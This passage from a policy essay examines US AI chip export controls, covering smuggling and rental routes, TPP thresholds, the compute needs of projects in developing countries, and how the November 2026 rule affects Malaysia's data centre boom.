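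Chinese customers can rent AI chips abroad without buying or moving them. Heim pointed out that an AI chip, unlike a missile, can be used remotely. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, more than a sixth of the country's projected total. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers.

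The diffusion rule would have barred authorised operators from renting chips to companies from outside the top tier for training the largest models, but would have let them rent chips for running models. The November 2026 rule instead limits the total compute a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, almost regardless of how they use it.

The last route is theft. Heim said that a thief who copies a model's weights, the parameters set during training, no longer needs the GPUs. That is true of training, but serving the stolen model to millions of people would still take a great many. Heim put the cost of compute for one model above the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations at more than $100 million. AI companies place copies of their models in many countries to be near users and because some governments want data to stay at home, and each copy gives thieves another target.

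These routes call for different rules. Country-wide licence requirements help most against resale and hidden ownership. Rental calls for rules about a data centre's customers, which BIS now has. A Brazilian government supercomputer that serves no Chinese companies raises no rental problem, however large it is. Theft calls for better security wherever companies keep their models. The case for the licences that Brazil and Indonesia have needed since November therefore depends mainly on resale and hidden ownership.

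### Why limit quantities

Harithas reads the diffusion rule's caps as an admission that BIS could not police every data centre. Caps would at least reduce the amount of compute available to leak. If one chip in twenty reached China whatever BIS did, a country with 500,000 chips would leak 25,000, and one with 50,000 would leak 2,500. A country that imports far more chips than its own businesses can use also has spare ones to rent out or resell, and Chinese customers are likely to pay well for them.

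The same reasoning explains why the diffusion rule restricted small orders less. A buyer in the middle tier could have imported up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, as long as BIS received notice. That would have been more than enough for most universities or hospitals.

The logic is sound but incomplete, because leaks need not be a fixed share of imports. A smuggler who wants 2,500 chips needs only a few willing buyers, and could find them in a country that imports 50,000. Surplus also depends on local demand, which the caps ignored. India, with about 3 gigawatts of data centres planned, would have had the same basic allocation as Yemen. Indian demand might well have used up that allocation, leaving no surplus to divert.

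The caps also had a purpose less related to leaks. BIS said in its FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that it wanted to reduce the risks from unchecked proliferation of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. Each middle-tier company that met its security conditions could have had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in any one country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, far more than the basic allocation. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set even these larger limits about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would require.

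Defenders of the caps can argue that middle-tier countries should themselves be targets, because each additional government with a frontier model might misuse it or fail to protect it. But few developing countries are close to building one. In April 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended keeping limits like the caps on countries that could leapfrog the United States, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while letting small quantities of chips keep flowing easily everywhere else. A cap on nearly the whole developing world was much broader than that. Harithas, who thinks the United States has good reason to worry about diversion, adds that telling countries they may not try to compete is quite different from telling them they were never going to win.

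### Security standards as a condition of supply

BIS can refuse to allow chip exports to a data centre in Jakarta, but it has no general power to inspect the site or tell its operator how to protect its servers. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that BIS used its power over exports in the diffusion rule by restricting them everywhere, then offering exemptions to operators that agreed to track their chips and report on them. A licence requirement can therefore be useful to BIS even if it intends to approve most applications.

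The diffusion rule set demanding conditions for authorised operators. They had to meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems and undergo an outside audit every year. They also had to detect tampering, have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and stay free of ties to the armed forces and intelligence services of embargoed countries. They could store the weights of the most advanced closed models only at sites that met these standards and belonged to companies from the top tier. They could still let customers use such models over a network, because this does not give customers a copy of the model.

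Anyone would want many of these safeguards in a data centre that holds a model capable of helping to make weapons. They are also expensive, and the cost is hardest for small operators to bear. Harithas notes that big American cloud companies already follow many of the required procedures. Goodrich wondered whether a cloud supplier in Nepal would get through the process and, if not, whether it should have been building an AI data centre in the first place. A Nepalese reader might object that Americans would not bear the consequences of excluding such a supplier.

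Other conditions were meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. A US company with the most generous authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country. These limits would not have made the chips in those countries any safer.

Defenders see no contradiction here, because they regard the American lead as a matter of security in itself. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the controls, national security requires technological leadership. But a Malaysian could accept that chips should not reach the Chinese army without accepting that Malaysia should stay a generation behind. Preventing diversion is the better argument to offer third countries, and it supports narrower rules.

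### Misuse and the countries least able to cope

The moral reply to the critics is that Brazilians have reason to accept the controls because the controls protect them too. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would spread beyond the country its makers attacked, and it would probably do most harm where hospitals are few and vaccines arrive last. Cyberattacks are also harder on governments with few security staff. In 2022 a criminal gang, without needing advanced AI, disabled so many of Costa Rica's public systems, including those for tax and customs, that the president declared a national emergency. If fairness between countries matters, protection from such harms should count as well as access to compute.

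BIS wrote about threats to American security and foreign policy, so this argument applies the agency's reasoning to people who were not its main concern. The argument is most convincing for surveillance, whose victims may live in the country that buys the chips. The diffusion rule would have required authorised operators to ensure that their chips did not support censorship, unlawful surveillance or the abusive collection of genetic data. A government that wants chips for those purposes may complain that the controls are unfair to its citizens, even though those citizens are better off without the chips.

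The severity of a harm supports a particular licence requirement only if the requirement makes the harm less likely. Refusing chips to a Brazilian ministry helps prevent a pandemic only if those chips, or a model trained on them, would otherwise have reached someone dangerous. Poor countries may also need AI for their own protection. A country with few doctors or security engineers has a lot to gain from software that can do part of their work.

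Even if the controls protect everybody, they burden some countries more than others. Chip sales to Brazil need a licence and sales to Kenya do not, although both countries get the same protection, so Brazil can still ask for compensation. The moral reply answers the charge that the controls sacrifice developing countries for America's benefit, but not the request for help with the burden.

### Selling to China while licensing Brazil

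Critics can also question whether the US government believes its own account of the danger. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. Ten months later it required licences for chip sales to Indonesia and Brazil because the chips might end up in China.

The January rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, about a third more than an H100, and sets a limit on how fast they can exchange data with their memory. They must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter has to make nine certifications, and these are the main ones:

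- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and the exports will not take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- The computing power shipped to China in the form of a given chip will be at most half of what American customers have received in the same form.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, and BIS will receive a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
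- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips.

BIS can still refuse an application that meets all of these conditions. But the limit of half of American sales is high. If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory, China could receive 100,000, twice the basic allocation that the diffusion rule would have given Brazil for three years. The supply condition also protects only American customers, so it doesn't prevent sellers from filling a Chinese order before a Kenyan one.

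BIS can partly answer the charge of inconsistency. Nvidia's B200, which has more than twice the processing performance of an H100, is far above the January performance limit, so chips diverted through Brazil could include some that China cannot normally buy. A smuggled H200 also escapes the conditions on legal sales, because nobody has counted it towards the volume limit or checked that its user is a civilian. These are good reasons for some check on shipments to countries from which chips are smuggled, but not for treating an H200 in São Paulo as a grave danger when BIS is prepared to let a vetted company in Shenzhen have thousands. The two policies would fit together better if Brazilian buyers needed a licence only for chips above the January performance limit and reported their other purchases.

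People who want strict controls everywhere can answer more simply that selling to China was the mistake. Harithas wrote in 2025 that China still faced stubborn shortages of compute for running AI models at scale. If the limits on third countries are meant to preserve that shortage, selling H200s directly to China undermines them. On this view, the inconsistency justifies tightening the rules for China rather than loosening them for Brazil.

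John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the B200, but the statement does not mention the H200, which BIS would have presumed too dangerous to sell to China a year earlier.

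Part of the explanation may be that BIS did not draft the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen that happen before. The strict controls on third countries lost some of their moral force in January, because it is harder to ask Indonesia to make sacrifices to keep chips from China while American companies apply to sell them to China.

The January rule is hardest to defend in its treatment of the poorest countries. BIS opened case-by-case review only to buyers in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre company in Shenzhen could therefore apply for H200s with some hope of success, while a university in Kinshasa could expect a refusal because the Democratic Republic of the Congo is under an embargo related to its wars.

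## Do the controls touch only frontier chips?

Defenders of the controls often reply that ordinary users have little to fear from them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the diffusion rule, it promised that its controls would "address only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development". A rule aimed at the frontier could cover only the best processors of the day, or it could also cover older ones, but only in the quantities needed to train a leading model. BIS has used both kinds of test, and the defenders' reply is much more accurate about quantities than about chips.

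### How BIS scores a chip

BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8).

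Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that some chips have a different TPP at different bit lengths, and that the highest one counts. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The most powerful chip in their survey, which runs to the end of 2025, is the B300. Its TPP is about 56,000 (14,000 × 4), or 3.54 times that of an H200, because it is exceptionally fast at 4-bit arithmetic.

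A chip belongs to the main controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each under 4,800, and customers could wire them together.

A second category covers somewhat weaker chips. These have a density below 5.92 and either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Even the diffusion rule required licences for these chips only in the D:1, D:4 and D:5 country groups, with exceptions for some allies.

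The table applies these tests to six Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 2.5 | In neither category |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Main category |
| H100 | 2023 | 15,800 | 19 | Main category |
| L4 | 2023 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Main category, on density |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 2025 | 6,700 | 8.9 | Main category, but see below |
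| B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | over 30 | Main category |

The A100 exceeds the main threshold of 4,800 TPP by just 4 per cent. It was close to the best chip available when BIS set that threshold in 2022, but a B300 now has about eleven times the A100's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years, so a fixed threshold soon falls behind. They calculate that the rules restrict buyers to performance that the best chips surpassed in 2020.

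The L4 is an even clearer counterexample. It is a small, 72-watt card that Nvidia sells for running trained models and processing video, and it has about an eighth of an H100's TPP. It still falls in the same legal category as the B300 because its performance is high relative to its chip area.

The main threshold also happens to fall between the V100 and the A100, the chips that separate "Compute South" from "Compute North" in the census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. For a country whose suppliers need licences, the controls therefore cover the chips that would move it from South to North.

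When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (BIS press release, 2026). But BIS did not raise the total processing performance (TPP) threshold at which a sale to Brazil or Laos needs a licence.

Defenders can reasonably argue for leaving the threshold where it is. A dangerous calculation is no safer because faster chips exist, eleven A100s can do much of the work of one B300, and better algorithms let developers get more out of old hardware. These points may justify controlling the A100, but defenders who make them can't also claim that the controls affect only frontier chips.

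### The limits counted in chips

The claim about quantities is stronger. BIS wrote in 2025 that its earlier controls had addressed the danger of even small numbers of advanced chips reaching particular countries and users. The diffusion rule, by contrast, was meant to restrict quantities large enough to train the most advanced models. BIS stated its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so dividing a limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips allowed.

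| Limit | TPP | A100s | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule: licence-free purchases per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 5,400 | 1,700 | 480 |
| Diffusion rule: basic allocation per country through 2027 | 790 million | 158,000 | 50,000 | 14,100 |
| November 2026 rule: compute a data centre can supply to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence | 12 million | 2,400 | 760 | 210 |

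The generous licence-free allowance renewed each calendar year, so a buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The country allocation limited how many chips were installed at any one time, so buyers could replace failed chips. BIS could also double the country allocation for governments that gave security assurances.

These amounts were below the frontier, though the country allocation was not far below it. Meta reported that its chips ran at about 40 per cent of their peak speed when it trained Llama 3 models. At that rate, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the diffusion rule's threshold for the most advanced closed models. The country allocation of 50,000 could do it in about two months. On paper, a government that put its country's whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model of that size.

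A limit set in TPP allows fewer new chips as each chip gets more powerful. If performance kept doubling every 1.43 years, a limit that allowed 50,000 of the best chips at the start of 2025 would allow fewer than 12,000 of the best chips available three years later. The newer chips would have the same total TPP, so the loss is smaller than it sounds, and they would take up less space.

But the B300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, which many developers use to run finished models, though less often to train them. On the 16-bit or 8-bit numbers more common in training, it scores only about 36,000, so a limit filled with B300s would provide about a third less computing power for such work than one filled with H100s. The chips' combined memory bandwidth, the speed at which they can read data from memory, would also be about a third lower, and this often determines how fast a model can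 answer. The problem is likely to get worse because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues show, calculation speed has been growing much faster than memory bandwidth, which takes more than three years to double.

### What typical projects need

Most developers in poorer countries are not trying to train a frontier model. A university might want to adapt an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, to a local language. A government might want a chatbot that answers questions about farming, health or benefits. A more ambitious programme might train a mid-sized model from scratch.

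**Adapting a model to a local language.** In 2024 researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Japanese by training it further on about 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes six calculations per parameter per token, according to a standard estimate from 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, that comes to 4.2 × 10²¹ calculations, which a single server with eight H100s could perform in about 15 days. The 70-billion-parameter version would take eight such servers nearly three weeks.

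Japanese has far more digital text than most African languages, so a Hausa or Amharic project would probably run out of text long before it needed this much compute. Lighter methods need even less. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters in 24 hours on one professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, by compressing the model and training only a small set of added parameters. Their method works well for training a model to follow instructions, but is less suited to training it in a language it handles poorly.

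Suppose a national chatbot service has 10 million users who each ask five questions a day and receive 500-token answers. It must produce 25 billion tokens a day, or an average of about 290,000 a second. In a 2024 industry benchmark, Nvidia reported that eight H200 chips running the large version of Llama 2 produced about 31,000 tokens a second. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average and the chips run at half the benchmark speed, the service needs about 450 of them. A smaller model might need a tenth as many. But models that generate long reasoning before answering can easily produce ten times as many tokens, which would raise the total from 450 chips to 4,500.

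**Training a mid-sized model.** Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 took 1.46 million H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter version and 7 million for the 70-billion-parameter version. On 1,700 H100s, the smaller model would take about five weeks and the larger a little under six months. DeepSeek-V3, which put its Chinese developer among the world's leading AI companies at the end of 2024, took 2.8 million hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. It would take about ten weeks on 1,700 H100s. These figures leave out failed runs and earlier experiments, which can add a lot of computing time.

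All of this would have fitted well within the diffusion rule's limits except the largest version of the reasoning service, which would have needed part of the country allocation or three years of licence-free purchases. So the defenders were mostly right about quantities under the diffusion rule. But BIS never enforced it, and the rules that replaced it test quantity much less often.

### Small orders and gaming cards under the current rules

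*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a commentary for investors, lists the small-order exemption among the provisions that BIS deleted in November 2026. Morrison Foerster also reports that the November rule removed several of the 2025 licence exceptions but kept one for companies that manufacture or develop the chips.

The deletion makes no difference in India, Kenya or Nigeria, where buyers now generally need no licence for any number of chips. But it removed what would have been the main protection for small buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the developing countries on the older lists. A supplier now needs a licence to send even one data centre chip in the main category to a Brazilian university.

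But the exemption would have been awkward to use. It covered only exports directly to the chips' final owner and excluded sales through distributors, from whom many universities buy their equipment. The buyer also had to certify that the order would not take it over the annual limit.

Gaming cards have their own exemption. The RTX 5090 in the table has a TPP well above 4,800, but before 2025 a licence exception already allowed chips of this kind into D:1 and D:4 countries if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt could therefore buy workstations with powerful gaming cards. For D:5 countries, the supplier had to notify BIS first, and officials could then check for military links and ask whether the buyer planned to combine the cards in a cluster.

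This exception is older than the diffusion rule and is not one of the two that Gayed lists as deleted. It is less clear how it applies to the five countries added in November. The diffusion rule had extended it to every destination outside D:5 and Macau, but the older version named only D:1 and D:4, which do not include Brazil or Malaysia. BIS probably did not mean to require a license for gaming computers sent to Brazil while exempting those sent to Vietnam, but a careful seller would check the amended text before shipping.

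Gaming cards can meet many research needs. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 33 billion parameters on a single 24-gigabyte consumer card in less than 12 hours. But gaming cards are a poor basis for a national service, because they lack the fast connections that let data centre chips work as one machine, and Nvidia's software licence forbids most data centre use of them. Older data centre chips are no better. Eight V100s would take about four months to complete the 15-day language project, and in 2025 Nvidia dropped support for the V100 in new versions of its main programming software.

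### Universities, national programmes and data centre hubs

For universities, the reply holds in most developing countries because their suppliers don't need a licence, but it fails in the countries where they do. An eight-chip server for adapting a language model is far from the frontier, yet it needs the same kind of permission as a shipment of 10,000 B300s. Permission may be easy to get. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for applications outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer belonged to a company from one of those places. If BIS treats the five new countries in the same way, a Brazilian university should usually get its server eventually.

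Applying for a license is a burden even when approval is likely. One commenter on the first controls warned BIS that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" by refusing legal sales. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand its rules, but it simplified some of them. Over-compliance is a bigger danger for a university than for a large cloud company, because a seller may decide that an order for one server isn't worth the paperwork. The reply is plainly wrong for D:5 countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where BIS presumes that it will refuse a license.

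National programmes vary much more in size. India's shared pool, which rents GPUs to researchers and start-ups, had about 38,000 by early 2026. If they were as powerful as H100s on average, which probably overstates their power, the pool would have used about three-quarters of the diffusion rule's country allocation. In February 2026 the government announced another 20,000, which on the same assumption would have taken the pool past the limit even without counting private companies' chips. India and its companies could have applied for more, but the limit would have applied equally to a public programme shared by many small users and a single frontier training run, despite how different they are.

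India faces no such limit now. Brazil has no numerical cap either, but its planned government supercomputer would need a licence whether it held 500 chips or 5,000. The controls therefore affect the project, though defenders can still say that it is free to pursue any ordinary purpose if BIS approves it.

Commercial data centre hubs, such as the one around Johor in Malaysia, come closest to what defenders have in mind, because they buy the newest chips in very large numbers. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 50,000 H100s would use around 80 megawatts, including cooling. Harithas expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, nearly eight times as much. A rule that restricts such a hub does restrict frontier-scale computing, although that does little to help a government that has built an investment strategy around the hub.

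The November threshold for serving Chinese companies is much lower. Three of Nvidia's large racks, each with 72 B300s, exceed it, and a big data centre has hundreds of racks. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the restriction by saying that this much computing power can train or run advanced models. That is plausible, since 760 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. But a Chinese bank or carmaker might need as many chips just to run its customer service. An operator in Johor that rents three racks to such a company needs a licence, even though neither company is trying to build a frontier model.

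## How much of the compute divide do the controls cause?

A Brazilian university may have no AI server because it lacks the money, electricity or staff, rather than because of the licence requirement. Measuring the effect of the controls requires estimating how much compute a country would have had if the United States had never restricted chips.

### Comparing countries with and without licences

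Researchers can't observe how much compute a country would have had without the controls, but they can estimate it from a similar country that was not subject to them. Since November 2023, for example, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Egypt but not to Morocco. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Egypt had 1,000 H100-equivalents just before the change and 2,000 two years later, while Morocco went from 500 to 2,000. If Egypt would otherwise have quadrupled its compute as Morocco did, it would have reached 4,000, so the controls reduced its total by 2,000.

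Economists call the full comparison "difference-in-differences" because it compares the change in Egypt's compute with the change in the other country's. Someone who saw only that Egypt's compute doubled might conclude that the controls did no harm, and comparing only the two countries' final totals would show no effect because they are equal.

The method works only if the two countries were on similar paths before the controls, and many obvious pairs were not. The United Arab Emirates has needed licences since 2023, yet it has far more AI chips than Kenya, which has not needed them. The Emirates have more chips because they are rich, have cheap energy, and have a government determined to build data centres, not because licences attract chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, an Emirati AI company.

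The controls' effects can also spill over from one country to another. If a company gives up on Egypt and builds in Morocco instead, the comparison overstates the harm to Egypt and the region. It misses some of the harm if investors avoid Morocco because they fear the US will extend the controls there next.

A good estimate would need chip counts for each country and year, which nobody publishes. The cloud census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues can show roughly when and where the divide existed, but not how many chips the controls kept out of Egypt.

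### A divide older than the controls

That census uses data from October 2023, weeks before the United States extended its controls beyond China to other developing countries. At that point almost no seller needed a licence to ship AI chips to Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The A100 had been on sale for three years, yet China and India were the only developing countries whose public clouds offered it or anything better.

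Licence requirements for those countries cannot have caused a gap that predates them. The later figures also offer the critics little support. By 2025 the number of countries with AI chips in the public cloud had grown by only three. Most of the countries still without such chips, including Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, were outside the country groups that needed licences, and BIS never enforced the diffusion rule that would have covered them.

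*AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) compared the spread of AI in 16 lower-middle-income countries and four European ones, using data on trade, joint research and knowledge transfer between companies. It found a large but narrowing gap. The trade data stop in 2020, two years before the first AI chip controls. Joint research papers are a poor guide to how many chips a country has, but the study is further evidence that poorer countries were behind for reasons other than American licensing.

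The controls explain little or none of the present compute shortage in most developing countries. They could still have slowed the growth of compute since 2023 in places such as Vietnam and Egypt, and could slow it from now on in Malaysia and Brazil.

### Price, power, credit, skills and customers

Kennedy (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* that AI infrastructure gathers where capital is available, energy is reliable, and politics and regulation are stable. He notes that roughly 700 million people still have no electricity and more than 2.5 billion are offline. Some of these obstacles matter much more for a data centre than others.

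Price is a good explanation for the absence of frontier clusters in poor countries, but a weaker one for the absence of small clusters. By World Bank figures for 2024, a $30,000 data centre chip costs about four months of economic output per person in the United States and nearly 14 years of it in Kenya, but the buyers are governments and companies, so national output is the better comparison. A thousand chips would cost $30 million, or about 0.025 per cent of Kenya's annual output. A cluster of 100,000 would cost $3 billion, which is 2.5 per cent of Kenya's output and more than a quarter of Malawi's.

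Nigeria's grid typically delivers about 5,000 megawatts to more than 200 million people. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need 80 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of that. Reliability is a harder problem than capacity, because the grid often fails and operators who cannot tolerate an outage have to pay for diesel generators.

**Credit.** Lenders charge more where they see more risk. The International Energy Agency estimates that capital for a solar plant costs more than twice as much in developing economies as in rich ones. Data centres probably face a similar difference. According to Kennedy, development banks are used to financing power plants and ports, and find AI services harder to evaluate.

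**Skills.** UNESCO counted about 120 researchers per million people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2018, against more than 4,000 in North America. Few of these researchers work on AI, but the ratio gives some idea of how hard it is to hire people who can run a cluster or use one well.

The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2024 that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones. A data centre with few local customers has idle chips, which its owner still has to pay for.

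A rough calculation shows how much three of these obstacles add to the cost of computing. It spreads the price of a $30,000 chip over five years with interest, counts electricity only while the chip is in use, and leaves out buildings, networks and staff.

| Conditions | Cost per hour of useful work |
|---|---|
| Credit at 7 per cent, power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, chip busy 80 per cent of the time | $1.20 |
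| Same, but credit at 15 per cent | $1.44 |
| Same as the first row, but diesel power at 30 cents | $1.52 |
| Same as the first row, but chip busy 20 per cent of the time | $4.34 |
| Credit at 15 per cent, diesel power, busy 20 per cent of the time | $5.59 |

Expensive credit and diesel power each add less than a third to the cost, while a shortage of customers more than triples it. That shortage may be why cloud companies have put so few AI chips in countries where no American rule stopped them. A data centre can sell to customers abroad, as Malaysia's do, but then it competes with data centres in places that have cheaper power and credit.

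Unlike export controls, these obstacles mainly raise the cost of compute, which a determined government can offset by, for example, subsidising electricity. If BIS refuses a licence, that can rule out the purchase altogether, however much the government is willing to spend.

### How a licence can stop a project that would have been approved

Critics can accept all this and still argue that the controls do damage that would not show up in a list of refused licences. A developer has to commit money to land, power and buildings long before the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre will make its owner $200 million in profit if BIS approves the chips and lose $400 million if BIS refuses and the hall stands empty. If the chance of refusal is one in five, starting now is worth $80 million on average (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 400), so the project looks sound.

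But the owner could wait six months to see how BIS treats other applicants. If waiting cuts the profit to $180 million but lets the owner find out about a refusal before building, waiting is worth an expected $144 million (0.8 × 180). So the owner waits, even though BIS would probably approve the application. Even if the chance of refusal is only one in 20, waiting is about as good as starting. A government can therefore delay a lot of investment with a rule it rarely uses, or with one that investors only expect it to adopt.

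This argument shows more firmly that the controls delay projects than that they cause countries to lose them. Most of the waiting projects should go ahead if BIS soon shows that it approves ordinary applications, but developers may build in another country if BIS decides slowly or unpredictably.

The Emirates' experience suggests that even a successful application can take a long time. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), Washington granted some of the country's licences only after months of negotiation. G42 had to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, remove its Huawei equipment and partner with Microsoft. G42 had a wealthy state behind it, but a start-up in Jordan probably could not meet such conditions.

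Critics can also reasonably reply to the evidence from countries such as Kenya that the controls would naturally have little effect where there is no electricity or demand, because few people there are trying to buy chips in bulk. The controls matter in countries that have overcome the other obstacles. The Carnegie commentary similarly predicted that the diffusion rule would mainly affect the few countries with the ambition and ability to build large data centres. An average over all developing countries would hide this effect, and would miss the future harm to a country that fixes its power supply and then finds that it needs a licence.

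### Malaysia's boom and the November rule

Malaysia is the best place to look for such an effect because it had power, land, investors and customers. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that approved data centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 (0.4 per cent of all approved investment) to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (43.9 per cent). During that time, American suppliers generally needed no licence to ship chips to Malaysia.

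This boom happened despite uncertainty about American policy. Investors kept applying after BIS published the diffusion rule, and after Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand. They may have doubted that Washington would follow through.

The American controls on China even helped create the boom by sending Chinese companies abroad to rent chips. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. (Singapore's pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022 also sent business across the border to Johor.) If the United States had never restricted chips, Malaysia might have fewer data centres today. A fair account of the controls' effect on Malaysia would weigh this gain against whatever Malaysia loses under the November rule.

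On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. "If the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute," one investment banker told Teoh. The critics' argument about uncertainty predicts such delays.

But it is not a clean test, because the same week investors learned more about an investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with Nvidia chips. YTL Power, whose data centre business is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed. The industry was also already facing questions over financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on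 DC boom* (2026).

Approvals may also have slowed earlier. Mustaffa puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at RM123.5 billion, across 86 projects. Subtracting the first half leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. One weak quarter may mean little, since a few large projects can change the total, but it is a reason not to attribute every fall in investment after November to the rule.

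Shares in MN Holdings, a company exposed to the data centre boom, fell by as much as 19 per cent during the day on 17 November, after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, a Johor property consultant, told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" rather than fled. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be built.

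That last estimate sounds worse than it is, because much of the signed capacity was speculative and many of the plans were never likely to be completed in full, whatever BIS did. The same man explained that operators reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, since the profit if demand arrives can outweigh the penalty for not using it. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than the roughly 20,000 megawatts that all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024.

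Governments in the region have mostly tried to reduce the uncertainty by cooperating. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked Washington, among other things, whether data centres could still serve third parties. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency warn data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. Singapore's government said it was working with affected companies to understand the likely impact, according to Ang.

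The rule affects some operators more than others. The Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty, an American data centre company, pointed out that the rule was still interim. Her company has less to fear because of the exemption for American-owned businesses. Nvidia's cloud partners already had to keep Chinese customers below half of their business, so they should have other customers to rely on. Smaller local operators will find the rule harder to cope with. The banker who spoke to Teoh said that no lender would finance a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it, and that some companies would have to spend more on lawyers.

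Losing Chinese customers would hurt Malaysian builders, banks and electricity suppliers, but it would not necessarily leave Malaysians with less compute to use. An operator with unused capacity has a reason to charge local companies and universities less. The rule therefore mainly harms Malaysia's economy, and only partly its people's access to AI. Critics who treat every cancelled data centre as a widening of the compute divide are confusing these two harms.

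### If chips are scarce, who goes without?

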